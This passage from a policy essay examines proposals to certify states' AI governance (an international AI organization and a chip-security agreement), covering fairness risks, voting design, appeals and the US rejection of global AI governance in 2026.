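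The group gives no overall scores and warns readers not to treat the results as a judgment or ranking of any country, or to draw conclusions that would exclude countries outside the sample. It says a missing record may mean only that its researchers could not find one. Governments that publish little online will therefore look less prepared than they are. The method does not count general cybersecurity and data-protection laws unless they mention AI, which probably disadvantages small governments that apply old laws to new problems.

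The 2026 recommendations drop the programme's earlier idea of tying countries' reputations to such assessments. They include joint testing, shared incident reports and cheap public tools in local languages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the programme, also helped write the 2023 proposal for certifying states.

### How a measure could become a condition of access

Despite the warning, anyone can turn the grades into a ranking. The report charts each country's grades, so an analyst could score them from four points for an S down to none for a D, then add up the 22 indicators. A country with a B on every indicator would score 44 out of 88. So would a country with an S on half of them and a D on the rest, even if one of those Ds meant it had no way to report a dangerous incident. Someone who saw only the totals would think the two countries equally safe.

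A total like this would appeal to busy people, who could use it without a treaty. A bank might use it when deciding whether to finance a data centre in Cairo, and an AI company when deciding where to offer its strongest model first. Banks already use FATF's grey list this way, though FATF does not require it. An official could also cite a low grade to justify refusing an export licence, and a later regulation might make the cut-off legally binding.

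Governments could instead use the same grades to decide where to send help. The writing group wants them to use such assessments to set priorities for building capacity, so a D in incident reporting could bring a poorer state money and trainers. Poorer governments that cooperate with an assessment would be wise to settle beforehand how others may use the results.

### The six questions, asked of AI rules

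| Question | International AI Organization | Secure Chips Agreement | AI laws in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is judged? | Whole states | Whole states, largely on evidence about companies and data centres | Models and companies |
| Who judges? | A board with reserved places for the most advanced states | An agency of, probably, American allies | Officials of the EU, California, New York and South Korea |
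| How definite are the criteria? | Not yet written; they would include how well regulators perform | Not yet written | Mostly published, though EU rules let developers set their own risk criteria |
| What can the judges withhold? | Export markets, chips and models | Large quantities of the newest chips | A market for one model; money through fines |
| Do insiders meet the test? | Not the 2023 example of a standard | Members would have to, on paper | The same rules cover local and foreign companies |
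| Does meeting it bring admission? | To markets, yes; chip exporters could add other conditions | Yes, after reassessment | In the EU, yes, for that model |

The table leaves out the secret American benchmark and the chip export rules, which do worse than the certification proposals on several of these questions. A developer cannot read the benchmark, and an Indonesian company cannot escape the chip export rules by improving its security.

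### Design choices that would change the answers

A certification scheme could avoid much of what made the standard of civilization unfair. It would need a public list of requirements and a deadline for each decision, which Japan had in its 1894 treaty and China lacked for decades. Because AI changes quickly, the organisation could revise the list every year but give states without frontier developers two years' notice of changes. A standard that a frontier state recommends without giving reasons should probably not bind anyone else.

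Votes are harder to arrange. Weighting them by GDP would give low-income countries less than 1% of them. Consensus gives every state a veto in theory, but Trager and colleagues note that in practice it tends to favour powerful states. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, offers a better precedent. It gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic members, and splits each group's votes equally between North and South. An AI organisation could likewise require majorities of both frontier states and other states before adopting a standard.

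Such votes would mean little if the EU and the United States kept separate lists. Members would also have to promise to accept a certificate as enough for entry to their markets.

If duties scaled with capacity, most poorer states would have almost none. The IAEA already suspends most inspection requirements for states with very little nuclear material, under a small quantities protocol. A country with no data centre above 1,000 advanced chips and no large developer has almost nothing to license, so the organisation could certify it on a simple declaration. Belfield's proposed chip registry could check that declaration at no cost to the country, because reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would cover most of the chip trade. A state would need a real regulator only once it had such a data centre or developer. It could then use the shared monitoring service, with fees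 set by national income.

An appeal helps only if the state keeps its access while the appeal runs. If the ban applied at once, the country with $300 million of sales at risk would lose $150 million during a six-month case, and could be worse off even if it won. The people hearing the appeal should not work for the organisation or for a competitor's government. A state should also be able to start a case alone. FATF requires a state to find two allies before it can get an evaluation reviewed.

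Several poorer states could share one laboratory if importers accepted its results. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), a Google.org-funded study by Faveri, Shank and colleagues, describes consistent rules across countries as a way to lower barriers for newcomers and lists certification as a possible unifying layer. Trager and colleagues describe how bodies that test electrical goods under the International Electrotechnical Commission review one another's work, and countries cannot demand duplicate tests. On that model, an African Union institute could invite European and Asian testers to examine its methods, and Europe would then accept its reports.

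Even with all these changes, an honest company could still be excluded because of its government's failures. The scheme could let a company in an uncertified state qualify alone by accepting direct monitoring, as the EU let one Angolan airline fly to Portugal while banning the others. This would weaken the pressure on the government to regulate, because its best exporters would no longer need it to. For software, where a company can often accept remote checks, fairness to companies that have done nothing wrong seems worth the slower reform.

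### Who would enforce the rules without the United States?

The American government opposes any institution of this kind. At the New Delhi summit in February, Michael Kratsios of the White House said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

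An import ban could hardly work if the United States did not join. The United States would have no certificate, so members would have to refuse products containing American AI, including much of the software their own companies use. They would probably exempt the United States instead. Ghana would then need a certificate to sell software in Europe while the United States, a far more powerful state that develops frontier AI, would not, which would be closer to the nineteenth-century double standard than anything in force today. The chip agreement would fail more directly, because the United States is the most important of the five suppliers it depends on.

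American officials do not object to standards as such, and the government wants other countries to adopt its cybersecurity standards for AI (Starks, 2026, *U.S. wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards*). It also offers access to American technology through partnerships. In June Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" by working with other free-market economies instead of building everything at home (IANS, 2026, *US rejects global AI governance*). Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States wanted "allies and partners" to share the benefits of AI (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

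For a poorer state, partnership may be quicker and cheaper than certification. But a partner has no published test to pass and nobody to appeal to if Washington changes its mind, so some poorer governments might prefer a fair certificate. Some also want firmer international action on safety. Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, told the Security Council that it could not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, though he warned against both over-regulation and under-regulation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

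Unlike the United States, China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and its ambassador warned the Security Council against "digital hegemony". But either country can veto any binding Council measure, and so far the two have agreed only on what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.

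The EU could still act alone, since it already has the power to keep models off its market. It has not proposed certifying other states, and does not need to under its present law. Such a scheme would most likely start with a coalition of the EU and a few allies. Trager and colleagues consider starting small in this way, partly because it may be the only way to reach agreement soon. The coalition could do without software imports from Togo or Bangladesh, but not from the United States or perhaps China, so it would probably enforce its rules mainly against states too small to retaliate.
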